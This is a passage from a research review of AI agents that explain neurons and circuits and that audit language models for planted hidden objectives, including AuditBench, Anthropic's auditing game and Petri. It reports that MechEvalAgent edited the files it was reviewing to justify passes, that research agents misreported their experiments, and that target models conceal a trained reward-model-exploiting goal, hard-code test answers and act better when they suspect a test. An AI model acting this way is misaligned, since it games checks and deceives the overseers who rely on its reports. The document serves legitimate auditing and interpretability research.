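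Some of MAIA's failures came from its tools. The image editor sometimes removed the wrong object or none, and Stable Diffusion had trouble with requests like a flagpole without a flag. Replacing Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3 improved the descriptions, and Rott Shaham and colleagues concluded that the quality of the tools limited the agent more than its ability to use them. Two other failures they list, confirmation bias and drawing conclusions from very few images, don't fit that conclusion. In one case MAIA generated an underwater scene that activated the neuron more than any photograph had, then stopped and wrote a label that fitted only that scene. The instruction to revise only after stronger activations may have encouraged this.

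A year later, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested MAIA more strictly, using the newer GPT-4o on 200 neurons from two vision models. Crowd workers marked which images matched each description, and the researchers estimated how well those marks correlated with the neuron's activation over the whole image collection, including weak activations. MAIA's average correlation was 0.125. CLIP-Dissect, which picks a label using an image-and-text model without an agent, averaged 0.160, and Linear Explanations, which fits its labels to the full range of activations, averaged 0.195.

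The result is hard to dismiss, even though two of the researchers had invented both winning methods and MAIA's instructions had asked only for what activates a neuron most. MAIA cost $65 per hundred neurons on one model and $116 on the other, and the first run produced no description for about 30 of the 200 neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues attributed its low score to descriptions that were too specific to cover weaker activations and to quality that varied between neurons. They expected agents like MAIA to do better on sparse autoencoder features, which tend to represent one concept each.

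### A system that finds features and explains them

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) tested an agent called InterpAgent on such features, mainly in Google's Gemma 2 models. MAIA has to be told which neuron to study, but InterpAgent can start from a request such as "find features selective for Spanish text". It works in two loops.

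The discovery loop generates groups of prompts, records how strongly every feature fires on each prompt, and clusters prompts that produce similar activity. It then tests statistically for features that fire more in one group than in the others, correcting for the thousands of features tested. A language model rejects nearly all of the candidates. For Romance languages, it kept 18 of 2,453. The method also worked on individual neurons in a small network trained on Python code. Human researchers had taken roughly a day to identify four important neurons by hand, and the system found two of them in under two minutes.

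The explanation loop starts from a description of one feature. The agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, then measures the feature's activations on them. It scores the description in seven ways, including detection, fuzzing and the size of the gap between the two sets of activations, and rewrites it to address the weakest scores. One feature was originally labeled as "knowledge and understanding expressions" about technology. After testing, the agent found that the feature responds mainly to informal French, which the original label had missed.

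To see how often refinement helped, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ranked each original description against the versions from up to four rounds of rewriting. A rewritten version came top for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. They read this as a consistent improvement, but one original was competing against four rewrites. If all five were equally good and the ranking were random, a rewrite would come top

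4/5 = 80%

of the time. Gemini and Claude are about at that level and GPT-4o mini is well below it. The right benchmark is lower if the four rewrites tend to score alike, and would fall to 50% if they always did, so the win rates leave the question open.

Results for the French feature suggest that chance plays a large part. Its four rewritten descriptions have nearly the same meaning, but the gap in activation between texts that should activate the feature and texts that should not ranged from 2.53 standard deviations to −0.72. The negative gap means that the texts that should not activate the feature activated it more. The ranking of the descriptions is also somewhat circular, because it used the same seven scores that had guided the rewriting.

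Compute was not much of an obstacle. With GPT-4o mini, the loop cost about $0.006 per feature, which is 34 times the cost of a single description but only about $6 for a thousand features.

### Careful explanations with low scores

To find out what an agent would need to fix, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's explanations of 50 features of Gemma-2-2B, as they describe in a LessWrong post on their work in the autumn 2025 cohort of the SPAR research programme. Delphi is EleutherAI's library for labelling features with a fixed procedure. They judged 19 of the 50 explanations (38%) faulty. Seven were too broad or too narrow. Seven described the text that activates a feature when the feature is about what the model will write next. Two were wrong, and three were unclear or far too long, including one that took 89 words to say what a person said in 14. The sample is small and comes from one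 layer of one model, with explanations written by Claude Haiku 4.5.

They then built an agent on the same Claude model, with tools aimed at these faults. It could sample weak activations, write texts meant to disprove its hypothesis, and steer the target model by turning a feature up or down while the model wrote. In targeted runs, it corrected some of Delphi's mistakes. For example, Delphi had explained one feature as responding to the preposition "on", but the agent found that it responds to nouns related to television. On average, however, the agent did no better than Delphi. The comparison covered 27 features and included explanations by human interpretability researchers, who could test their own prompts and steer the model.

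| Explanations by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

Individual cases suggest that the experts' explanations were not simply worse, despite their lower scores. For one feature, Delphi wrote "The phrase 'so far'" and scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's explanation, which also covered "thus far" and "to date" and specified which word in each phrase activates the feature, scored 59%. If the expert was right about the other two phrases, the more complete explanation scored lower. For another feature, the expert recognised that it predicts a next word related to applications. That explanation scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%.

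Detection and fuzzing apparently measure how easily Claude Haiku 4.5 can use an explanation to sort passages. Accuracy helps with that, but so does brevity, and qualifications that make an explanation more accurate can make it harder to apply. Knowing what a feature does to the output barely helps with sorting. The experts were less than two points behind on the embedding score, which does not depend on a model following qualifications. However, that score agreed poorly with human ratings when Paulo and colleagues tested it. The belief that the experts' explanations were better also rests on Parkhamchuk and Payne's own criteria and manual testing.

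They suggest another reason for the results: many features may have no clean description, which would cap every method's score. Feature quality clearly matters, since the best available score averaged 91.6% for features that fire mostly on a single token and 76.7% for the most diffuse ones. But a cap would explain only why the agent tied with Delphi, not why the experts scored 14 points below the agent. The agent and Delphi also hadn't reached the cap, because a simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring explanation beat them both.

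The scores also affected the agent's behavior, because it could check them as it worked. On one feature it tested four theories over five rounds, then spent 45 attempts rewording its answer to gain 2%, without investigating further. It rarely used the steering tool, which could have exposed the faults that Delphi missed most consistently, because steering results did not raise the score. As Parkhamchuk and Payne adjusted its instructions, its explanations became more like Delphi's. In several runs it found a correct explanation, then made it worse while trying to refine it. The agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, which was expensive for results that only matched those of a fixed pipeline.

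### Better explanations or better evidence

Experiments improved the result most clearly when the fixed examples lacked the case that mattered. Rott Shaham and colleagues gave MAIA such a task, whose success could be measured without anyone scoring an explanation. They trained an image classifier on four breeds of dog, each shown mostly against one background, such as snow or a beach. The classifier partly learned the backgrounds, and its accuracy was only 73.1% on test images with the pairings changed. MAIA examined 50 of its neurons and kept the 22 that seemed to respond to a breed regardless of the background. A new classifier that used only those neurons reached 83.7%.

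When GPT-4V chose neurons from their top images alone, the resulting classifier scored 69.0%, worse than the original. The version that ran experiments used the same model, so its gain probably came from the experiments. A neuron's top images may all show a corgi on a beach, which leaves it unclear whether the neuron detects the dog or the beach until it is tested on a picture of a corgi in the snow. The test used only one artificial dataset, but it is better evidence than any of the explanation scores.

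For routine labelling, the agents improved the evidence more reliably than the explanations. Their logs show which hypotheses they tested and what happened, so a person can check a label. But the agents often used that evidence poorly. GPT-4 already had the score for "train" and the values at 5, 6 and 7 when it wrote its wrong answers, so more experiments would not have helped. Parkhamchuk and Payne saw a similar problem in runs of 60,000 to 350,000 tokens, where their agent made useful observations early on but left them out of the final explanation. When they gave it a tool for saving notes and rereading them before it wrote its answer, its explanations consistently improved.

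## Agents that explain circuits, and how their explanations are checked

Explaining how a model carries out a whole task takes more than knowing what one neuron responds to. GPT-2 small, for example, uses 18 attention heads to predict that John gave the drink to Mary. A researcher has to find those heads, then work out what each one contributes. Algorithms had largely automated the search by 2023, but people still wrote the explanations.

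*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced an algorithm called ACDC. The user supplies prompts that show a behaviour, such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17, and similar prompts that do not show it. ACDC works backwards from the model's output, replacing the value of one connection at a time with its value from the other prompts, and deletes the connection if the model's predictions barely change. It does not explain what the remaining connections do. On the year task it kept 68 of 32,000 connections, all of which human researchers had also found. The results depended heavily on the settings, and the algorithm tended to miss components that push against the right answer.

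### An agent against six published circuits

In March 2026, Haklay and colleagues tested whether an agent could write the labels. They took six circuits that people had already found and explained, and compared the agent's explanations with the published ones. The circuits range in size from 8 attention heads that help GPT-2 small complete acronyms to 64 heads that help LLaMA-7B track which object is in which box.

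The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1 and studied one component at a time. It could see how strongly a head attends to each earlier token, and it could apply the logit lens, which converts a component's output directly into next-token probabilities. Both methods show only correlations, so the agent's instructions also required activation patching. A fourth tool numbered the tokens in a prompt so that the agent could target the right position in its experiments. Once the agent had described every component, Claude grouped the components with similar functions.

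In one run, the agent studied a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small. The head's published label is "name mover", because it copies the recipient's name to the end of the sentence. The agent saw in its starting data that the head attends mainly to the person who isn't giving anything, and it proposed five explanations. To distinguish between them, it wrote sentences with other verbs ("Emma listened to"), with the names in reverse order, and with a third person. It concluded that the head picks out the recipient of an action when the recipient is human, but not when it is a company or planet. This is more specific than the published label. The agent also wrote, without evidence, that this specialisation "makes evolutionary sense".

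Over all the runs, the agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per component over 4.5 rounds. In the baseline, Claude received a fixed batch of results, including patching with randomly chosen prompts, and explained each component in a single pass. GPT-5 judged both systems by matching each explanation to one of the published descriptions. Both systems' explanations agreed with the human ones fairly often, and overall the agent did no better than the baseline. The grading was also rather lenient. The circuit for the year task has only two published descriptions, so choosing one at random would be right half the time.

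### What agreement with a published answer is worth

Some of the published answers were doubtful, so an agent could score lower for describing a head accurately. One head in Pythia-160M, another small language model, was labeled a "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments did not consistently show it attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. They also rechecked the heads that supposedly fetch the right object in the box-tracking circuit. One of them attended most to the right object in only 17% of 500 examples, and in 66% its output pointed to a wrong object from the prompt.

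The score also didn't measure how a system reached its answer. The agent invented test sentences, such as one about a company sending a proposal to a client, and could drop a hypothesis that failed. The one-shot system could do neither, yet it received the same credit for the same conclusion. This may partly explain why the agent's extra freedom made no visible difference to the results.

The most serious problem was memorisation. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1, without tools or web access, about the Mary-and-John circuit, it correctly listed all three name mover heads by layer and number, and all four heads that suppress the repeated name, though it made mistakes elsewhere. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. Claude's memorisation was easy to miss while it worked because its explanations were still imperfect and it never mentioned recognising the task.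 One explanation from the one-shot system used the term "name mover", but most avoided the original terminology. Any test that grades agents on published findings has this weakness, and it is especially hard to avoid here because people have explained so few circuits.

A model can also guess an answer it has never seen. Claude said it did not recognise the box-tracking circuit, but after reading a single example sentence it outlined a mechanism broadly like the published one. An obvious way to do such a task is to link each object to its box, find the box in the question, and copy the object.

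Good results from cheaper systems may also reflect guessing. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used no agent. They had GPT-5 mini read descriptions of a circuit's features and sort the features into labelled groups, at a cost of $0.05 to $0.60 per circuit. This can take a researcher one to two hours by hand. On 100 prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the groups included the intermediate step (here, Texas) 97 times. But GPT-5 mini had read the prompt and could have inferred the step from that alone. The team therefore tested the groups by changing their activity in the model being studied. Suppressing them made the right answer less likely and amplifying them made it more likely, so the groups did affect the model's output. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture the known structure.

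Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, rely less on a language model's prior guesses. Their pipeline groups neurons by measuring which input words drive each neuron and which next words it promotes. A language model then describes each group, and a simulator scores the description, much as in OpenAI's method for neurons. On eight groups from the Dallas type of question, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for outputs, while human labels averaged 0.78 and 0.65.

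### Adding noise and swapping heads

To find out whether Claude was using the experiments or its memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results of the tools on the Mary-and-John task. They shuffled each result and mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

noisy result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

The agent sees the real data when α is 0 and only shuffled values when α is 1. The accuracy of both the agent and the one-shot system barely changed until α reached about 0.7, then fell sharply. Both were using the data, since a system that only recited the published circuit would have stayed as accurate at every α.

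The flat stretch below 0.7 is harder to interpret, because Claude could be relying on memory to compensate for bad data, or the real pattern could still be visible. Suppose a head gives the recipient's name 0.8 of its attention. With α at 0.6, the name keeps at least 0.32, and the shuffled part adds 0.48 to some random word. This would mislead anyone who saw only one prompt, but over ten prompts the random word would keep changing while attention to the recipient's name stayed high. The sharp fall doesn't rule out memory either. A model might remember the answer and still defer to data that contradicts it, so we can't tell from this test how well Claude would have done on an unfamiliar circuit.

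Haklay and colleagues also proposed a check that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's behaviour. A head has one set of weights that decides which positions it reads from (KQ) and another that decides what it writes (OV). The researchers swapped each set separately between two heads, h₁ and h₂, and measured how far the model's next-word probabilities moved:

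distance(h₁, h₂) = ½ × (√JSD for the KQ swap + √JSD for the OV swap)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. They did this for every pair of heads in a circuit, using 40 prompts per task. They then computed a silhouette score for each head:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the head's average distance from the others in its group, and b is its average distance from the nearest other group. A head with a = 0.2 and b = 0.3 scores 0.33. A negative score means the head behaves more like the heads in another group than those in its own. The table gives average scores for five of the circuits.

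| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-shot system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems beat random grouping on every circuit but usually did worse than the published human groupings. On four of the five circuits, groupings with higher silhouette scores also agreed significantly better with the published ones, but on Pythia-160M there was no relation. The silhouette score is useful for choosing between runs, which varied a lot. On the acronym circuit, each system's best grouping scored 0.30, higher than the published one. But the score only measures which heads belong together, so an agent that grouped the name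 movers correctly would get the same score even if it described them as punctuation detectors.

### Circuits whose answers are known

Khan, Kohli and colleagues avoided both doubtful and memorised answers in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (June 2026). Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, contains 84 small neural networks that other researchers had compiled from short programs and then retrained so that their weights looked more natural. Each component implements a known part of a program, so its true function is known. One network computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", so the input c, x, a gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. The team left out the two versions of the Mary-and-John task because models might remember the answer. The circuits have 163 components in total, about two each, so they are much simpler than most of those Haklay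 and colleagues used. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a later benchmark, tests how well agents find features in a much larger model.

The team's agent, HyVE, explains one component at a time in a loop of observing, hypothesising and validating. It plans a measurement, then writes and runs Python code for it. It forms a hypothesis from the results and designs an intervention that could refute it. If the hypothesis fails, HyVE tries again, taking the failure into account, up to three times.

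In the network that counts x's, HyVE with Claude Sonnet 4.6 first examined the MLP in the first layer, a block of neurons that processes each position separately. The block's output for "x" differed from its outputs for other letters by about 2.65, while those other outputs differed from each other by at most 0.07. HyVE hypothesised that the block marks every x. To test this, it replaced the block's output for an x with the output recorded for a c. The swap had 97% of the expected effect, so the network behaved almost exactly as if the letter were a c. The reverse swap had 99% of the expected effect.

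After explaining every component, HyVE assigned each to one of five broad categories and described the task as a whole. Two LLM judges graded the descriptions, and the lower grade counted. The last two rows of the table come from human ratings of 17 components.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components in the right category | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
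| Quality of component descriptions (0–1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Tasks described correctly | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code runs without an error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Hypothesis follows from observations (0–2) | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.41 |
| Validation plan tests the hypothesis (0–2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

Always choosing the most common category would be right 44% of the time, so the category scores are less impressive than they look. The descriptions are a harder test, and even the best models averaged less than 0.6 on them.

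### Where the loop broke down

For each of the three commercial models, 16 of the 17 hypotheses followed fully from the agent's own observations. Most of the problems came later, in designing and running the tests. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code runs failed, and it left the most components unresolved of the three commercial models. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its plans often tested only part of the hypothesis. Many of the failures came from ordinary programming mistakes, such as wrongly shaped arrays, misused helper functions and off-by-one positions. Khan and colleagues think better helper functions would prevent some of them.

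A weak plan is harder to fix, because the code runs and its result looks like confirmation. In the network that counts x's, the second component is an attention head that averages the x-marks over all positions so far. According to one description, the head attends mainly to the x's. That is wrong, because a head that attended only to x's would average only ones. One validation plan for this head was to replace its output with an average value and see whether the network's answers got worse. They would get worse under either explanation, so the test could only show that the head mattered.

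Hypotheses may be a larger problem than these ratings suggest, because a hypothesis can follow from the observations and still be wrong, especially if the agent measured too little. Only one person rated the hypotheses. Two people rated the plans and agreed only modestly, so the gap between Claude and Gemini on plans means little. Removing the validation stage made little difference to the quality of the descriptions, which fell from 0.58 to 0.51 with Claude and from 0.46 to 0.45 with GPT-5.4, although Gemini's accuracy on whole tasks dropped from 83% to 69%. Validation as the agents practised it therefore corrected few first guesses. This is consistent with their tests often being weak or failing to run, but it doesn't show how much good tests would have helped.

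The fixed loop did ensure that the agent tried to test its claims. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, using the same underlying model as HyVE but no prescribed workflow. Claude Code described as many tasks correctly as HyVE, about 77%, although its component explanations were worse. But it ran a causal intervention in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other 4 it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network, which a grade based only on the task description would not reveal.

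### Adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B

To see whether HyVE worked outside such small networks, Khan and colleagues tried it on a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses for sums of the form A + B + C. The circuit was published after the commercial models' reported training cutoffs, so they were less likely to have memorised it. Some of the ten components were easy to misinterpret. Backup heads matter only if others fail, and some late components seem to produce the answer according to the logit lens, but removing them has little effect. For example, the answer was among the top five tokens in the last MLP's output for 57% of prompts, yet removing that MLP lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99%.

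Three people rated each description against reference answers that the team had worked out through its own interventions.

| | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had given the best descriptions on the small networks but did badly here because it often mistook correlation for causation. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but the reversal is a reason not to assume that a good score on tidy artificial circuits will carry over to a real model.

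Claude's work on one of the backup heads shows how the loop was meant to work. Claude first hypothesised that the head was a main route for the third number, and predicted that removing it would hurt accuracy. Accuracy didn't drop, so Claude revised its hypothesis and proposed that the head might be a backup that matters only when two other heads are missing. It then removed all three, and accuracy fell well below the level with only the other two removed. A system given a fixed batch of results would have had this one only if someone had included that combination in advance.

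### An agent that checks the research

AgenticInterpBench can grade an agent only where people already know the answer. For new findings, someone has to check the work itself. Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, argued that agents could already run interpretability experiments and that the bottleneck had become reviewing and trusting those experiments. One agent had supposedly validated a circuit, but it had only checked that the circuit's components were on the list it had started from. Other agents reported removing components that their code had not removed.

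Tan's group built a second agent to catch such failures. As Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, describe it, MechEvalAgent runs on Claude Code and reads a study's code and data along with its report. It checks three things:

- **Coherence:** whether the code follows the plan and the results support the conclusions.
- **Reproducibility:** whether the code runs, and whether a fresh session of the model, working from the plan and code without the report, gets the same results.
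- **Generality:** whether the finding holds for at least one example in another model or on new data, and whether any new method works on a similar task.

The team tested MechEvalAgent on 30 studies: ten replications of known results by agents, ten studies of open questions by agents, and ten human research projects. It found at least one reproducibility failure in over 90% of them and a coherence failure in 80%. In a replication of the Mary-and-John circuit, the research agent wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis, but the circuit it had found retained −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning that on average it slightly favoured the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent was repeating a conclusion it remembered from the literature. In another study, people had missed that an agent computed its main score on the first 20 examples instead of the full dataset,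 without saying so.

Three of the researchers checked the same studies by hand, one person per study, and spent an average of 2.2 hours on each. MechEvalAgent usually needed less than half an hour for an agent's study and about an hour for a human one. It caught 67 of the 87 problems that people found and reported 51 more. Its verdicts agreed with theirs more than 80% of the time, but only about 45% when it couldn't run the code. One of the 20 problems it missed was a value of +0.13 for a neuron, labeled as an average across several tasks although it came from translation alone.

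The 51 extra problems are probably a mix of real problems and false alarms. Many come from code that people had no time to run, and the researchers rated MechEvalAgent's reasoning highly, though it was their own system. They ran it three times per study and recorded a failure if any run reported one, so a single mistaken run could add to the list. When they required two of the three runs to report a failure, they recorded fewer failures and agreement with people rose to 89.4%.

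MechEvalAgent made some of the same mistakes as the agents it was checking. In early runs it sometimes edited the files under review to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this, so the team had to restrict its access to those files. It sometimes altered code it was supposed to copy and run unchanged. It also tended to avoid negative verdicts and to award a pass when the checklist was ambiguous. It agreed with people on whether code was redundant only 30–40% of the time, partly because it penalised corrections its instructions had told it to allow. The team found these errors by comparing the agent's work with their own, which is slow, and Tan acknowledged that they didn't yet know how to evaluate such an evaluator.

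## Agents that look for hidden behaviours in a model

An alignment audit is a search for behaviour that a model's developers did not intend and may not know about. An auditing agent talks to the target model, and may also read its training data or inspect its internals. If the agent finds nothing, the model may be sound or the agent may have missed a problem, and nobody can tell which with an ordinary model. Researchers therefore test auditors on models in which they have planted a flaw.

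### The auditing game

In March 2025, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, described a test set up as a game. A red team trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a secret objective, and four blue teams who knew nothing about the training tried to find it. Because the red team knew the objective, it could grade the blue teams' reports.

The objective concerned reward models, which imitate human ratings and score a chatbot's answers during training. The red team trained the target on fake articles, abstracts and memos about 52 invented mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. It then trained the target to exploit 47 of these mistakes. The target also began to exploit the other five, so it had apparently learned a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models would score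 highly. The red team then trained it to hide this aim when questioned.

To win, a team had to trace the target's odd behaviour to the invented mistakes and list more than 90% of them. The table gives the time each team took to discover that the target had information about these mistakes.

| Team | Access | Researcher-hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights and training data | 1.5 | Solved |
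| 2 | Model weights and training data | 31 | Solved |
| 3 | The same, but no sparse autoencoders | 10 | Solved |
| 4 | Chat access only | Over 70 | Failed |

The winning teams all found the fake documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the pretraining documents they received. Team 1, a single researcher, gave the target a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which sparse autoencoder features became active. One of these features responded to text about reward models' mistakes. Team 3 used prefilling, writing the start of the target's answer and letting the target continue. When the answer began with a hidden scratchpad and a reminder of what not to mention, the target brought up reward models and an Oxford study that does not exist. The team was about to search the data for those words when it found the documents by searching for the name of an invented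 person.

Four teams of different sizes are too few to rank the methods, and the game may have been too easy for anyone with the training data, because the documents stated the secret. Anthropic later noted that interpretability tools had helped in this game by letting auditors trace the behaviour to the training data. Team 4 could have won in principle without that data, since Team 3 got its clues through chat alone, but it had far more possible explanations to rule out.

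### Three agents from July 2025

People can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An agent can start each time without that knowledge, so researchers can repeat an audit and measure which tools help. In July 2025, Anthropic reported tests of three auditing agents built on Claude.

The investigator agent played the same game as the human teams, with tools for chatting with the target, searching its training data and inspecting its internals. It won 13% of the time in single runs. Each run took three to eight hours, according to a reading-group summary by Boyer (2025) in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*.

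The agent's main weakness was fixating on early hypotheses. In one successful run, whose transcript Anthropic published, it had concluded by turn 30 that training with a reward model had given the target a commercial bias. At turn 126 it searched the training data, where it found more than 175 matches for the odd behaviours and came across the fictional Oxford study. By turn 132 it had corrected its explanation. It then continued for almost 650 more turns and ended with a broader, mistaken theory that the training data contained coordinated fabrications in virtually every field of knowledge. Its final list of 139 behaviours included the target's belief that the year was 2025. This was a side effect of the fake documents, and two of the human teams had also wasted time on it.

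Pooling raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent start from their findings, which according to Boyer meant ten randomly chosen reports. Separate runs can fixate on different ideas, so an idea that dominates one report has to compete with the ideas in the other nine. Pooling did not remove the difficulty of choosing between them. If each report independently had a 13% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of ten was right would be

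1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 75%.

The pooled agent won much less often than that. The calculation is rough, because runs of the same model may make the same mistakes, but it suggests that the agent sometimes had the right explanation and did not recognise it.

Anthropic's second agent builds behavioural evaluations. A researcher describes a behaviour, such as sycophancy, and the agent designs, codes and runs a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. The failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours, among which Boyer names self-promotion, hard-coding the answers to programming tests, and deliberately doing poor research. Some of the tests also had too few examples or used unrealistic prompts.

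The red-teaming agent looks for problems that nobody has described in advance. It held two conversations for each of 255 starting ideas and kept the 60 most concerning transcripts. These revealed 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person still had to read the transcripts to recognise them. The test was also somewhat artificial, because the researchers planted the behaviours by writing them into the target's instructions, and Boyer notes that the agent sometimes used those instructions to find the behaviours.

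The investigator's scores may also be too high because its developers had improved the agent on the same game they used to test it, a problem Anthropic acknowledged.

### AuditBench

Testing tools on a single hidden objective cannot show which ones work in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 target models built from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. For example, one target subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

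The team planted each of the 14 behaviours by training some targets on conversations that show it and others on documents that describe it. It then trained the targets not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method gave them discreet answers to imitate, and the stronger one also penalised confessions. These combinations produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2). Before the training against confessing, targets trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and those trained on conversations on about 9%. The stronger method reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

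The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made up to ten guesses about the planted behaviour. An LLM judge counted the audit as a success if any guess was correct. The team tried 13 sets of tools and ran each 16 times on every target, for a total of 11,648 audits, more than human teams could have run.

Sheshadri and colleagues announced in March 2026 that the agent succeeded about 37% of the time with chat alone. The figure was 35.5% in a later version of the paper, and the table uses the later figures.

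| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, a separate auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues plain text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. Both methods can draw out information that the target has learned to withhold when it answers as an assistant.

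User sampling worked especially well on the targets that favour Anthropic's researchers. These targets behave normally with everyone else, so the agent rarely noticed anything by chatting with them. When the agent had them generate user messages, the targets wrote as people who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the targets treated users from different AI companies. With user sampling, it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the target and 14 of 16 on another.

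The agent's success rate varied widely between targets. Across all the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on targets trained on documents and given the milder secrecy training, but only 22.2% on targets trained on conversations and given the stronger kind. On the second group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer auditing a new model would not know which group it resembled. The scoring is also generous, because a real auditor with ten suspicions would still have to find out which one was true.

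### Why good tools often failed to help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent, by running it on fixed prompts and having a judge decide whether the output pointed to the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test did not help the agent or made it perform worse, which the team calls the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the explanation is that the agent hardly used some of its tools. It never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it had prefilling, it often wrote an opening the target would probably have produced anyway, which revealed nothing. The helper model solved this by writing 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, and the success rate rose from about 35% to more than 50%, although the underlying techniques had not changed.

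Other tools distracted the agent. With the Petri material, it identified targets that care strongly about animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 of 64 with chat alone. Agents that had read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often, and in half of these runs they used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The summaries helped with some other behaviours. On targets that defer to users even when the users are wrong, the number of successful runs rose from 17 to 41. Steering targets for honesty was more harmful, because they often admitted to misalignment they did not have, and the agent followed up the false confessions.

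Even when the agent had good evidence, it sometimes drew the wrong conclusion. One target hard-codes the expected answers when it cannot solve a programming problem. The agent saw sparse autoencoder features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but it asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for hard-coding. Another target becomes peppier as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the agent called it sycophancy.

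The judge in the isolated test already knew the planted behaviour and only had to decide whether the evidence fitted, while the agent had to think of the behaviour first, which is much harder. Claude Haiku 4.5 was therefore limited more by its research judgment than by its access to the target, and the helper model worked by making some of the agent's decisions. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less of this help.

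### Audits that look like tests

Anthropic released Petri as open-source software in October 2025. To use it, a researcher writes a short description of a scenario. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates any tools the target model calls, and a judge model scores the conversation for behaviours such as deception. The target may recognise the simulation and behave better than it would with real users.

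A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. According to the commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, these texts indicated that Claude took 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark to be tests, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

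Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tried to make the scenarios more convincing. Researchers added concrete detail to the scenario descriptions, and a classifier checked each of the auditor's messages and triggered a rewrite of any that seemed implausible. These changes cut the rate at which Claude models said they were in a test by a median of 47.3%. But the more realistic scenarios also introduced opportunities for misbehaviour later and surrounded them with mundane material, and some targets missed them. A lower score for unprompted initiative could therefore mean that the target had missed the opportunity.

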